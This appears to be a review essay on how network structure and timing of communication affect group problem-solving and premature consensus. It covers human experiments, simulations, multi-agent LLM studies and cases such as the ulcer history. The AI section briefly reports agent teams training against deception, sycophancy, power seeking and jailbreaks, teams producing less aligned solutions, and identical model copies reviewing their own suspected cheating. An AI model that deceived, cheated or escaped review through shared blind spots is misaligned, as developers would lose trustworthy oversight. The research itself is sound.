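The two studies applied the labels "efficient" and "inefficient" to very different networks. Brackbill and Centola's "inefficient" network was a ring of ten people, each linked to four of the nine others and able to reach the rest in few steps. It was denser and took fewer steps to cross than the most "efficient" network that Mason and Watts tried. Both results would follow if groups did best at some intermediate level of connection, because Mason and Watts would have seen the gains from moving towards that level, and Brackbill and Centola the losses from going past it. The tasks differ too much to establish this, but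 the results contradict each other less directly than the labels suggest.

Differences in how people copy offer another explanation. In Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations, sparse networks did better when people copied the best solution they saw, and dense networks did better when people copied the most common one. Brackbill and Centola's leader board encouraged everyone to copy the best solution. Mason and Watts's participants were much more likely to copy a choice that two or three of their neighbours shared. According to He and colleagues, these participants also copied only partially and imprecisely, even though they could have copied exactly. Someone who picks a point near a neighbour's best one is still exploring, while someone who adopts a colleague's whole model abandons her own line of work.

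Barkoczi and Galesic also point out that people in Mason and Watts's efficient networks explored more than those in the inefficient ones. In the simulations, the modeller fixes the rule for when to explore. If people respond to quick access to good solutions by exploring more, a well-connected group need not run out of variety.

The result also depends on how long the experiment runs and how success is counted over that time. Suppose one group earns 70 points in each of 15 rounds, for a total of 1,050. Another earns 40 in each of the first eight rounds, then finds the best solution and earns 100 in each of the remaining seven, for a total of 1,020. The first group has earned more, but the second has the better solution and would soon overtake it. Mason and Watts's participants earned points in every round, which favours networks that spread decent solutions early. Brackbill and Centola measured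 the quality of the models at the end, when the rings were ahead. The complete networks were ahead after the first round, so stopping then would have given the opposite result.

Task difficulty explains why both kinds of network have advantages in the number-guessing experiments, but not why Mason and Watts disagree with Brackbill and Centola, since both pairs used landscapes with many peaks. Copying behaviour and the range of networks are more convincing explanations for that disagreement. None of these experimenters varied the network and the copying rule together, so the copying explanation still rests on simulations.

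### Combining discoveries and collecting facts

In the search experiments, only one person in the group needs to find the best solution. Some discoveries, however, require combining two lines of work. To build a telescope, for instance, someone must know how to grind good lenses and someone must know how to mount them. If everyone takes up lens-grinding because it succeeded first, no one will know how to mount the lenses, and the group won't be able to build a telescope.

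Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested this in 2016 by comparing fully and partly connected groups of the same size on a computer-based task. People in the fully connected groups learned from whoever was most successful, which sharply reduced the variety of their solutions. The partly connected groups kept more variety and developed complex solutions that no fully connected group produced. Hemmatian and colleagues also attribute the advantage of partial connection to the need to combine separately developed lines of work.

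The fully connected groups missed some solutions altogether, which supports keeping teams partly apart more strongly than an advantage in speed or average score would. But Derex and Boyd designed the task to require combination, and the experiment does not show how many real problems have this structure. It also does not favour isolation, since teams that never met could not have combined anything.

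Jesse Shore, Ethan Bernstein and David Lazer found in 2015 that people in more clustered networks collected more varied facts but proposed less varied theories. In their experiment, networks of 16 people, some more clustered than others, searched for facts about an imaginary terrorist attack and proposed theories about it. One plausible reason for the result is that people who can see what their neighbours already know have little reason to look up the same facts, but may find it easy to adopt the same theory.

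An organisation might therefore want its researchers to share data widely but keep their interpretations to themselves for a time. That would not remove the danger in Zollman's model, because the researchers in it already share only their results. Unlike in that model, anyone in the mystery could find the facts, whatever theory they held.

### Breaks in contact and late disclosure

An organisation can also limit copying by changing when people communicate. In 2018 Bernstein, Shore and Lazer gave groups of three the travelling salesperson problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Members saw each other's routes in every round in some groups, only in certain rounds in others, and never in the rest.

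| Contact | Finding the best route | Average quality of routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Often | Lower |
| Constant | Less often | Higher |
| Intermittent | Often | Higher |

Routes improved most when people saw each other's work again after a period apart. He and colleagues attribute the benefit of intermittent contact to people exploring independently again. People who had been working alone had new routes to show each other, and each could then build on the best of them.

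Bernstein and his colleagues also let some participants save their best route and reload it later. Like constant contact, this raised the average and reduced exploration, so people can settle too early on their own past successes as well as on other people's. Each group had only three people, so the experiment cannot show how breaks in contact would interact with the shape of a larger network. Participants could also compare exact route lengths, so unlike Zollman's doctors, they could not mistake a worse option for a better one.

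A simulation study, *Copy or collaborate?*, found a similar advantage in delaying copying. Its groups had ten rounds in which members could work on solutions jointly or copy each other. Groups that copied from the start lost variety early. When members worked jointly for at least one round before copying, the complete network had better best and average solutions than a line. One round of copying in a complete network is enough to bring everyone up to the level of the best member, so the group loses little by copying late.

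Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani studied the timing of disclosure in a real contest where hundreds of participants wrote software for a problem in computational biology. Under one set of rules, contestants disclosed their solutions during the contest, and others could reuse them. Under another, contestants disclosed their solutions only at the end. Boudreau and Lakhani reported in 2015 that disclosure during the contest efficiently steered people towards improving existing approaches, but limited experimentation and narrowed the search. They also describe a conflict between reuse and incentives, because contestants have less reason to work hard on ideas that rivals can take before the prizes are awarded.

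The contest is closer to real research than a game about cities, because its participants had relevant skills and worked on a problem that biologists needed to solve. It does not show that narrow search is always worse, since a group may do well to concentrate on one approach if that approach is good. Contestants competing for a prize may also share less than colleagues in one organisation would.

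These experiments suggest that managers could schedule when a group's members share results, rather than choosing between full communication and a permanently sparse network.

### Estimates and central figures

A group that only has to pool what its members already know can't lose a better option by failing to test it, but it can give one member too much influence. Becker, Brackbill and Centola studied such groups in 2017 by asking people online to estimate quantities, showing them the estimates of the people they were linked to, and letting them revise their own. In decentralised networks, where everyone had equally many links, the groups' average estimates became more accurate. In centralised networks, where everyone was linked to one central person, the averages moved towards that person's estimate and were more likely to get worse.

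Discussion can make a group's average estimate more accurate if people who are nearly right revise their estimates less than the others. Suppose the true figure is 50 and three people guess 50, 70 and 90, which averages 70. If the first person stays at 50 and the other two move halfway towards the average, the estimates become 50, 70 and 80, and the average falls to 66.7. A central figure can undo this benefit, since everyone moves towards her whether or not she is accurate. The DeGroot model predicts the harm done by a central figure, but it does not predict the improvement in decentralised groups if everyone gives the same weight to other people's opinions.

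The evidence on such groups is mixed. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and others in which seeing other people's estimates narrowed the range of opinions and made people overconfident. Zollman's survey describes another experiment in which a small-world network, with mostly local links and a few long-distance ones, gave more accurate estimates than a complete network, although the averaging model predicts that the complete network will be among the best.

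*Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) examined whether people work out what evidence lies behind others' guesses, as Bayes' rule requires, or simply follow the majority. Participants received private evidence about which of two states was true, guessed, and then guessed again after seeing their neighbours' guesses. According to Zollman's survey, many followed the majority in this experiment and a similar one, especially when they knew less about the network.

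In the bandit models, a ring gives a good theory some protection, but researchers who follow their neighbours' choices in this way would weaken it. In Zollman's medical example, Dora might give up the new treatment because Anna and Ben are both using the old one, even though neither has any bad results to report.

### Has anyone tested the choice between two options?

None of the experiments above tests the prediction from Zollman's model that people choosing repeatedly between a familiar option and an uncertain but better one will find the better one more often in a sparse network. In the search experiments, people can see how good a solution is, so bad luck never makes a better one look worse, the way it does with Dora's treatment. In the estimation experiments, people don't choose what evidence to collect.

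Zollman's survey cites no direct test either. The network experiments it lists under "search" all use landscapes, and the bandit experiments it cites study people acting alone. The survey warns against applying those bandit results uncritically to groups. So the Zollman effect in its original form still rests on simulations, while the related claim about rugged landscapes has some experimental support.

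The most closely related experiments study information cascades, in which people announce their guesses in turn. Zollman reports that groups mostly behave as the theory predicts and fail to use all the information their members hold. But some individuals follow their own evidence when, in theory, they should follow the crowd, and their guesses give later participants new information. In one experiment, people paid for private information more often than was worthwhile. If researchers put similar weight on their own results, they would keep testing an option for longer after others reported bad results. That might protect a dense network from agreeing too soon, as firm opinions did in Zollman's 2010 simulations.

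Zollman's original settings would be impractical for a direct test, because ten undecided people who all tried the better option would need hundreds of rounds on a cycle to become nearly certain of it. The settings of the medical example would be more practical. With a success rate of 60 per cent and one trial per person per round, the same ten people would need about 12 rounds in a complete network and about 38 on a cycle, where each person sees only their own results and those of two neighbours. Thirty-eight rounds is less than three times the length of Mason and Watts's game.

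The number of groups is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the true success rates were 89 per cent for the complete network and 97 per cent for the cycle, as in Zollman's simulations of ten researchers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, an experimenter would need about 155 groups of each kind, or 3,100 people in total. That is 17 times as many as Brackbill and Centola recruited. If each group played eight games, as Mason and Watts's groups did, and earlier games did not influence later ones, about 400 people would be enough. Detecting a difference between 95 and 97 per cent would require almost ten times as many groups.

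## Experiments with groups of AI agents

AI developers now give part of their research to AI agents, language models that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes frontier models as already helping to develop their successors. A developer can run many agents at once, but they are often copies of one model. Unlike human colleagues, who differ in training and temperament, copies with the same instructions may start from the same opinion and make the same mistakes, regardless of which agents communicate with each other.

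A small change to Zollman's model suggests how much it could matter if agents start with the same beliefs. Ten researchers who share every result settle on the worse option about 11 per cent of the time if each starts with their own random credence that the other option is better. If all ten start with the same random credence, the figure rises to about two thirds, because they always choose alike, as they would under a director who assigns everyone to one option. No network could bring it below 50 per cent, because half the time the shared credence starts below 0.5 and nobody ever tries the better option.

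### Sixteen copies on a map

He and colleagues repeated Mason and Watts's map game with 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI lets anyone download. They made 60 new maps at three levels of difficulty and used each on all eight of the original networks, for a total of 480 games. They told each agent that it was part of a network and should maximise its own payoffs, but gave no advice on where to begin.

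The agents chose the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so sixteen agents learned no more in the first round than one would have alone. The choice of network had no detectable effect on these groups' earnings.

He and colleagues then added one sentence telling the agents to pick their first point at random. Average payoffs rose by 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and groups with shorter paths between members now earned more, as human groups had. The difference between the networks with the shortest and longest paths was small, about 2.3 points. The human groups had searched different maps, so only the direction of the effect can be compared, not its size.

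| | Default agents | Agents with a random first move | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between members, first round | Almost 0 | Over 40 | 43 |
| Average distance between members, last round | 2–3 | 2–3 | 10 |
| Choices close to a neighbour's previous choice | 77% | 86% | 54% |
| Correlation between copying and payoff | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The extra sentence gave the agents different starting points, but they copied more than people did, and most were soon searching the same small area. By the last round, payoffs no longer depended on the network.

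Groups could lose variety quickly in this game and still do well. He and colleagues also tested two conventional search programs, which estimate the payoffs of untried points from those already tried. These programs copied about as often as the default agents and ended up just as close together, but their groups came within one point of the highest payoff in 91 to 99 per cent of games. The language models did so in 25 to 54 per cent of games by default and in 62 to 76 per cent with random first moves. The programs' copying correlated with high payoffs (at almost 0.9), while the language models often copied a neighbour's position whether or not its payoff was high.

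These results all come from one model with one set of instructions, and another model might not start at the centre. Like the human experiment, this one concerns path length, not density.

### Groups that write research proposals

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied a more open-ended task. Groups of agents discussed a research topic, such as reinforcement learning, and wrote a proposal with a hypothesis and a sketch of the method. Most of the agents were copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3. For each way of organising a group, the researchers ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics, and analysed more than 10,000 proposals in all.

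They measured diversity mainly with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different ideas a set of proposals contains. A program represents the meaning of each proposal as a list of numbers and compares every pair. Fifty identical proposals would score 1, fifty unrelated ones would score 50, and 25 copies each of two unrelated proposals would score 2. When five doctoral students in AI judged which of two sets was more diverse, the score matched the majority's choice 87 per cent of the time.

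Chen, Tong and colleagues assigned the agents different roles and concluded that authority reduces diversity.

| Roles in the group | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Doctoral students with no senior member | 8.08 |
| A senior leader directing junior members | 6.93 |
| A mixture of senior, mid-career and junior researchers | 6.08 |
| No roles | 5.57 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 |

In about 61 per cent of the discussions with a leader, members opened replies with deferential phrases such as "Building on" or "Excellent point", and they opened with disagreement in fewer than 1 per cent. But groups with a leader produced more varied proposals than groups with no roles. The students wrote about 1,200 words per discussion, compared with about 340 from the members under a leader, so the groups differed in more than rank. When all members had equal standing, agents playing senior researchers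 produced more varied proposals than agents playing junior ones. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that leadership itself narrows a group's ideas.

The reported effect of group size is also smaller than it looks. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the Vendi score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 to 0.47. The undivided scores are about 3.1 and 3.3, so the larger groups' proposals were slightly more varied. Each discussion produced one proposal however many agents took part, and the fall comes from dividing by seven instead of three.

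Changing how the agents communicated had clearer benefits. In one arrangement, known in management as the nominal group technique, each agent wrote down ideas before seeing anyone else's. In another, the agents talked in small subgroups whose membership changed at random every round, and saw only what their own subgroup wrote. Writing first produced the most varied ideas at the start. With subgroups, variety rose partway through, and agents criticised each other more in the later rounds than in open discussion. Chen, Tong and colleagues report that both arrangements increased diversity with only modest differences in judged quality. The benefit may depend on the model. Subgroups of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, produced less varied proposals, although that comparison did not fully control for the agents' roles.

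These scores compare the proposals of separate groups, not the opinions within one group. The 50 groups discussing a topic had no contact with each other, and the ideas within a discussion became somewhat more varied as it went on. A low score therefore means that isolated groups arrived at similar proposals. Presumably, open discussion draws each group towards the ideas its model already tends to produce. If so, an organisation that split copies of one model into isolated teams with the same instructions could still get much the same answer from every team.

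### Automated alignment researchers

In two Anthropic projects, AI agents worked on alignment. The agents in both projects ran their own experiments, posted findings to a shared forum and could reuse each other's code, so each team was close to a complete network.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

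Wen and colleagues gave each member of one team a different research direction and gave a second team no directions. The second team soon concentrated on a few ideas, such as training a model on its own answers. The first team kept a wider range of approaches, improved faster and finished with a higher score. Its members still read everything the others posted, so assigning directions preserved variety without cutting any links between them, as Nakajima's coordinator did with the boxes. But there was only one team of each kind, so luck may explain some of the difference.

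Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, got a different result. They gave teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to reduce one fault, such as deception, in a small language model. The agents began with a shared survey of the literature, and a leaderboard ranked every method they tried. Their methods converged heavily. Against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Against power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute this convergence to the dominant literature on each fault.

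They tested whether different starting ideas would help on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests. Seven teams received five different ideas from human researchers, one per agent. Seven more shared one human idea, and another seven received none. The researchers then sorted the agents' methods into eight families and measured how evenly the work was spread among them. The teams with five ideas began with a spread equivalent to 3.7 equally popular families, compared with 2.8 for those sharing one idea. Within about 20 methods this advantage had disappeared, and in the second half of the work all three kinds of team had a spread equivalent to about 1.3 families. The teams without human ideas finished with the highest average score, though the differences were within the margin of error.

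The two projects guided their agents differently. Wen and colleagues assigned broad directions, and had found during development that detailed ideas worked worse. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave their agents a complete proposal and let them drop it after a fair trial if something else clearly worked better. The agents also had a leaderboard, which makes it easy to copy the current best method. The second experiment is more reliable because it compared seven teams of each kind, but it covers only one fault. Together, the experiments suggest that a different starting point has a lasting effect only if something keeps the agents working on it.

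### Shared models or shared results?

Agents in a group may think alike from the start because they are copies, or they may come to think alike by learning from each other. Connecting each agent to only a few others cannot fix the first problem.

The experiment by He and colleagues most clearly separates a lack of variety at the start from a loss of variety through interaction. The default agents all chose the centre before exchanging any information, whereas the agents with random first moves started apart and then converged by copying. Wen and colleagues also saw little variety at the start. The large pool of research ideas they had Claude write in advance was heavily skewed towards a few directions, including the self-training methods on which their undirected team later converged. In Chen, Tong and colleagues' study, agents based on GPT-5.1 stayed within a narrow range of proposals under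 every arrangement of roles and links the researchers tried. They blame the loss of diversity mainly on how agents interact, but this result suggests that the model itself limits diversity, however the agents are linked.

The convergence of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's teams is harder to classify. The agents may have copied the leaders, or each may have reached the same method independently from the same survey and the same training. Removing the forum could help distinguish these explanations. The researchers removed it in a test on sycophancy, but compared the teams' scores, not the variety of their methods. The team with a forum reduced measured sycophancy by 23 per cent, and the team without one by 17 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than six percentage points, so the comparison cannot show whether sharing helped.

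Using models from several developers may not produce independent opinions, because models trained on much the same text may share many assumptions. Chen, Tong and colleagues mixed DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in some groups and found the same ranking of role structures. They also cite two 2025 studies in which different language models gave very similar answers to open-ended questions.

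Hemmatian and colleagues compare findings from networks of people and networks of language models, and see some of the same patterns in both. Adding members helps less as a group grows, and differences between members help until they are large enough to make the group unstable. Hemmatian and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Shen and others in which moderately sparse networks of language models did best. But the studies they review use many different tasks, and they warn that a finding about one kind of task may not hold for another.

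### Did the groups find the truth?

Researchers cannot tell whether a team agreed too soon by counting its ideas, because a team that settles on one family of methods may have found the best one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents changed course on two faults when another kind of training performed better. Across the ten faults, the breadth of a team's ideas did not predict its score. To find out whether a team agreed too soon, someone would have to develop the methods it neglected far enough to compare them with the ones it chose.

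One of their experiments came close to doing so. They ran two more teams, one on power seeking and one on sycophancy, that could test a method only if a separate AI judge rated it surprising. On power seeking, the new team matched the original team's score on the benchmarks, the standard tests that the agents were trying to improve. But its best method made the model behave far more safely in simulated conversations that neither team had optimised for. Of the original team's methods, 95 per cent were of one kind, and it had apparently missed a better approach. On sycophancy, the surprising method scored higher on the benchmark but did worse in the conversations. Because there was only one new team for each fault, the results only hint that the usual search stopped too early on power seeking.

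Quality ratings are an even weaker guide. DeepSeek-V3 rated the proposals written by copies of itself, and the averages for the different role structures were all between 7.9 and 8.5 out of 10. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a plausible idea that would fail could score as well as one that would work.

The alignment agents faced a stricter test, because their scores depended on how a trained model behaved. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But a higher score did not always mean a safer model. On deception, a mid-leaderboard method did as well as the winner in the simulated conversations. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic has found that teams of agents can produce solutions that are more effective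 but less aligned than those of single agents, so a team's score can rise while something it doesn't measure gets worse.

Much alignment research has no such test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research on tasks that are hard to supervise could contain systematic errors that both people and agents overlook, leaving developers falsely confident that a system is safe. The danger is greater if copies of one model also check the work. If each reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of missing a certain fault, five independent reviewers would all miss it about once in 3,000 cases, but five copies with the same blind spot would all miss it in one case in five. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's project, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and reviewed suspected cheating.

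None of these experiments reproduces Zollman's choice between a familiar option and an uncertain one. He and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Krishnamurthy and others in which single language models did not explore reliably in bandit problems without help from their instructions. Unreliable exploration would make premature agreement more likely, but the study did not involve networks. A direct test would be much easier with agents than with people, because an experimenter could run the required 310 groups of ten without recruiting anyone. But the agents would need different starting opinions, or the experiment would mostly measure one model's initial opinion.

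## What the record of real science shows

Zollman's example of scientists agreeing too soon is research on peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. He used it in 2010 to introduce his model of firm opinions and sparse links. The main cause of ulcers is a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, and antibiotics can cure them. But for about three decades in the mid-twentieth century, researchers concentrated on reducing stomach acid, and hardly anyone looked for bacteria.

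### The bacterial theory of ulcers

In 1875, two bacteriologists proposed that bacteria caused ulcers, and at almost the same time other researchers began to blame excess acid. Over the following decades, several people saw spiral bacteria in the stomachs of humans and animals, and a few doctors reported success with antibiotics. Antacids, which doctors first used against ulcers in 1915, also relieved the symptoms.

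In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of stomach tissue from 1,180 people. He found no bacteria living there and concluded that earlier sightings had come from contaminated samples. But the stain he used shows these bacteria poorly, and a silver stain would have revealed them.

Few people worked on the bacterial theory after that. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but no journal would publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him. By 1978 gastroenterologists were reporting that acid-reducing treatments controlled ulcer symptoms, but that the symptoms came back when treatment stopped. A year later the pathologist Robin Warren saw spiral bacteria in a human stomach, using a silver stain. He and Barry Marshall then studied 100 patients and found the bacteria only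 in people with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Most of their colleagues still believed Palmer. Marshall became so frustrated that he drank a solution containing the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Other researchers eventually replicated the findings, and Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Zollman reads this history as premature convergence. On his account, researchers were still pursuing both theories in the early 1950s, and almost all of them dropped the bacterial one because they had read the same convincing study. None of them reasoned badly, since a large, careful investigation outweighed scattered smaller reports, and following it would have been right if the acid theory had been true. "In hindsight, Palmer's study was too influential," Zollman wrote, although he admitted that it was probably idle to speculate about how this case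 might have gone.

Even on this account, the case differs from his model, in which the doctors have bad luck that more trials would correct. Palmer's error came from his method, so more biopsies with the same stain would have given the same wrong answer. The field needed someone to try a different technique as well as someone to persist with the theory.

### Was anyone still working on it?

In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) examined how much bacterial research was left for Palmer to stop. They searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for English-language articles from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcers, and analysed 162 of them. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those merely listed them among other possibilities. The string "acid" appeared in 145 of the articles.

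They also counted all the English-language ulcer papers in PubMed that matched certain search terms, before and after Palmer's study:

| Search term | 1943–1953 | 1954–1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | 10 | 13 |
| Acid | 71 | 136 |
| Vagotomy (an operation to reduce acid) | 234 | 205 |
| All ulcer papers | 2,579 | 3,251 |

The share of papers mentioning bacteria was about 0.4 per cent both before and after 1954, but it should have fallen if Palmer had ended an active line of research. Most of the ten earlier papers were not about the bacterial theory, and some were about infections that followed a perforated ulcer.

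Radomski and colleagues describe several other reasons for the theory's decline. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes. One of them, Edward Rosenow, thought that streptococci from infected teeth and tonsils caused ulcers, and recommended surgery to remove the sources of infection. Other researchers could not reproduce his results, and his theory had lost its support by 1940. Meanwhile, treatments aimed at acid were working. In 1943, the surgeon Lester Dragstedt and a colleague introduced vagotomy, which cuts the nerve responsible for acid secretion. It remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Many doctors also blamed stress or an "ulcer personality", especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. By about 1950, many researchers thought that several causes worked together, so they were not making the simple choice between two options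 that Zollman's model describes.

This would also explain why Palmer's mistake went unnoticed. Freedberg and Barron had warned in 1940 that the usual stain was unsuitable, and Palmer cited their study. Researchers looking for stomach bacteria would probably have spotted the problem. Radomski and colleagues add that a widely circulated study reaches more critics as well as more believers, a benefit of communication that Zollman's model leaves out.

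Their search starts with publications from 1943, so it cannot show when the bacterial theory declined, and it covers only work in English. It may also have missed papers about stomach bacteria that the database did not file under the causes of ulcers. Citation records from the period are too incomplete to show how many researchers relied on Palmer.

The ulcer case is still a good example of lock-in, because a community stopped testing a hypothesis that was better than its rivals and did not return to it for decades. But it is no longer good evidence that too much communication caused the mistake. Palmer's study probably helped keep the theory from reviving by making people doubt Warren and Marshall, but that is a smaller role than Zollman gave it.

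The success of vagotomy suggests a cause closer to the search landscapes than to the bandit models. Researchers may have left an undeveloped approach because accurate results showed that a rival already worked better. Alternatively, Zollman's mechanism may have operated earlier, if news of the failed attempts to reproduce Rosenow's work discouraged people from looking for other bacteria. However, nobody has shown that bacteriologists who missed this news kept looking for longer.

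A replacement for the ulcer case may be hard to find. According to Radomski and colleagues, it would have to involve a community that pursued a better theory and then abandoned it, mainly because misleading results had spread widely. Mendel's genetics and Wegener's continental drift are famous neglected theories, but neither seems to fit. When evidence turns against a good theory, some scientists usually keep defending it, so the field has a controversy instead of a consensus. The known cases are a biased sample, so the shortage of examples is only weak evidence that the Zollman effect is rare, but the effect still lacks a clear historical case.

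### When the same people confirm a claim

Large databases allow researchers to compare thousands of small scientific communities instead of relying on one famous case. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) studied published claims that a drug or other chemical raises or lowers the activity of a human gene. One such claim is that benzo(a)pyrene, a chemical found in smoke, lowers the activity of the gene SLC22A3. They checked these claims against LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots measured how human cells respond to thousands of compounds, and counted a claim as replicated if the robots measured a change in the same direction.

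Danchev and colleagues could check 51,292 claims, of which 55.6 per cent replicated, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. Most of these claims each appeared in only one paper, so the team could not use them to study communities. Their main analysis used 2,493 claims that several papers supported and for which the robots' results were reasonably consistent across different cells, doses and durations.

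They measured how centralised each community was with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 0 if everyone who has published on a claim has written the same number of papers about it, and rises as a few people write a larger share of them. The odds of replication in the most centralised communities were 0.36 times those in the least centralised ones, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.48. For example, if a claim from the least centralised community had a 75 per cent chance of replicating, a claim from the most centralised community would have a 52 per cent chance. They also predicted that a claim supported by many papers, all from one centralised community, would replicate only about as often as a claim from a single paper.

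Papers by the same people also tend to share methods and cite the same earlier work, so ten papers from one laboratory may all repeat the same mistake. Pairs of papers on the same claim agreed on the direction of the effect 98.9 per cent of the time if they shared an author, and 88.9 per cent if they did not.

The study measures influence by who produces the evidence, not by who communicates with whom. Independent teams who read all of each other's papers would therefore count as decentralised, even though they would form a complete network. Danchev and colleagues cite Zollman's 2007 simulations among their reasons for expecting the result, but they found a different kind of mistake. The centralised communities kept confirming claims that the robots' results often contradicted, whereas the only lasting mistake in Zollman's model is abandoning a good option. Real researchers can keep confirming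 such claims by repeating the same flawed method or leaving disappointing results unpublished.

Centralisation may be a result of a claim's unreliability rather than the cause. Newcomers can easily find an effect that is strong and real, so more teams will publish on it, while a doubtful effect may interest only the group that first reported it. Danchev and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adjusting for how much each effect varied between the robots' experiments. They also found that claims first confirmed by some of their original authors later had more centralised communities, perhaps because outsiders stayed away. However, part of that difference is automatic, because the overlapping early papers count towards the measure of centralisation.

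### When an eminent scientist dies

Scientists' deaths give better evidence about cause and effect, because their timing usually has little to do with the state of the field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) used these deaths to test the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths triumph because their opponents eventually die.

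They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. For each paper a scientist had led in the last five years of life, they used a PubMed program to collect other papers on closely related topics, and treated each collection as a small subfield. This gave them 3,076 subfields, averaging about 76 papers each at the time of the death. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive. The papers that the matched subfields were built around had appeared in the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, and the scientists were of similar age. One subfield was built around a 1998 paper in *Science* on how yeast forms spores, from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003. One of its comparison subfields was built around a paper on hepatitis C from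 the same journal and year.

The two groups of subfields had followed similar trends before the deaths and then diverged. The dead scientists' collaborators published less in the affected subfields, while people who had never worked with them published more. In their 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that papers by non-collaborators rose by 8.6 per cent on average, relative to the comparison subfields. Activity was declining in both groups by then, but more slowly in the subfields that had lost an eminent scientist.

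Many of the newcomers came from other fields, although Azoulay and colleagues had expected the dead scientists' competitors to take over. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

Eminent scientists do not seem to have kept outsiders out by controlling grants or journals. Only about three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, and most of the entry they observed was in subfields where the scientist who died had been especially accomplished. Control of resources mattered more after the death, when fewer outsiders entered subfields where the scientist's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. Outsiders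 also seem to have avoided subfields with tight-knit groups of collaborators or a narrow set of techniques.

The study therefore measures influence and, to some extent, control of resources. Communication may not have changed much, since outsiders could read the eminent scientist's papers before and after the death. In the hub models, a central person misleads a group because everyone sees her results or follows her opinion. In this study, outsiders with different ideas may instead have stayed away, much as Maitland hesitated to perform variolation in front of other physicians.

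It is harder to say whether the eminent scientists had been holding their fields back. Azoulay and colleagues suggested in 2015 that they keep their position "a bit too long". But citations measure attention, not truth, and a paper can attract attention because it brings an unfamiliar method into a field. The newcomers may also have been filling a gap left by the collaborators, who were publishing less, rather than responding to the end of an eminent scientist's dominance. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised very differently from the life sciences, such as high-energy physics, where a few huge collaborations do most of the work.

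Their comparison of similar fields with and without a leading scientist comes closest to an experiment, but it does not show how the same field would have done with fewer links between its members. The ulcer papers and the claims about drugs and genes do not show this either.

### AI tools and the range of topics

Researchers may also come to work on the same problems because they use the same tools, even if no one researcher has much influence over the others. The strongest study of this possibility is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), which *Nature* has accepted for publication. They analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, and used a language model to identify the 310,957 whose authors had used AI. Most of this period came before large language models, so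 the AI tools were mainly older kinds of machine learning.

To measure the range of topics, they used a program to represent each paper as a point in a space where papers with similar content lie close together. They then sampled AI papers and other papers from each field and measured how far each sample stretched across the space. The AI papers' range was typically 4.63 per cent narrower. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of about two hundred subfields. AI use was concentrated in areas with plentiful data, while a topic's popularity and funding priority made almost no difference.

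Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. So even if AI narrows research, they have little personal reason to avoid it. They are like the scientists in Kummerfeld and Zollman's model, who would rather leave risky exploration to someone else.

The 4.63 per cent figure compares papers that used AI with papers that did not. It does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much, since AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total. Papers that share a method may also look alike because their authors describe the same techniques, even if they study different things. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

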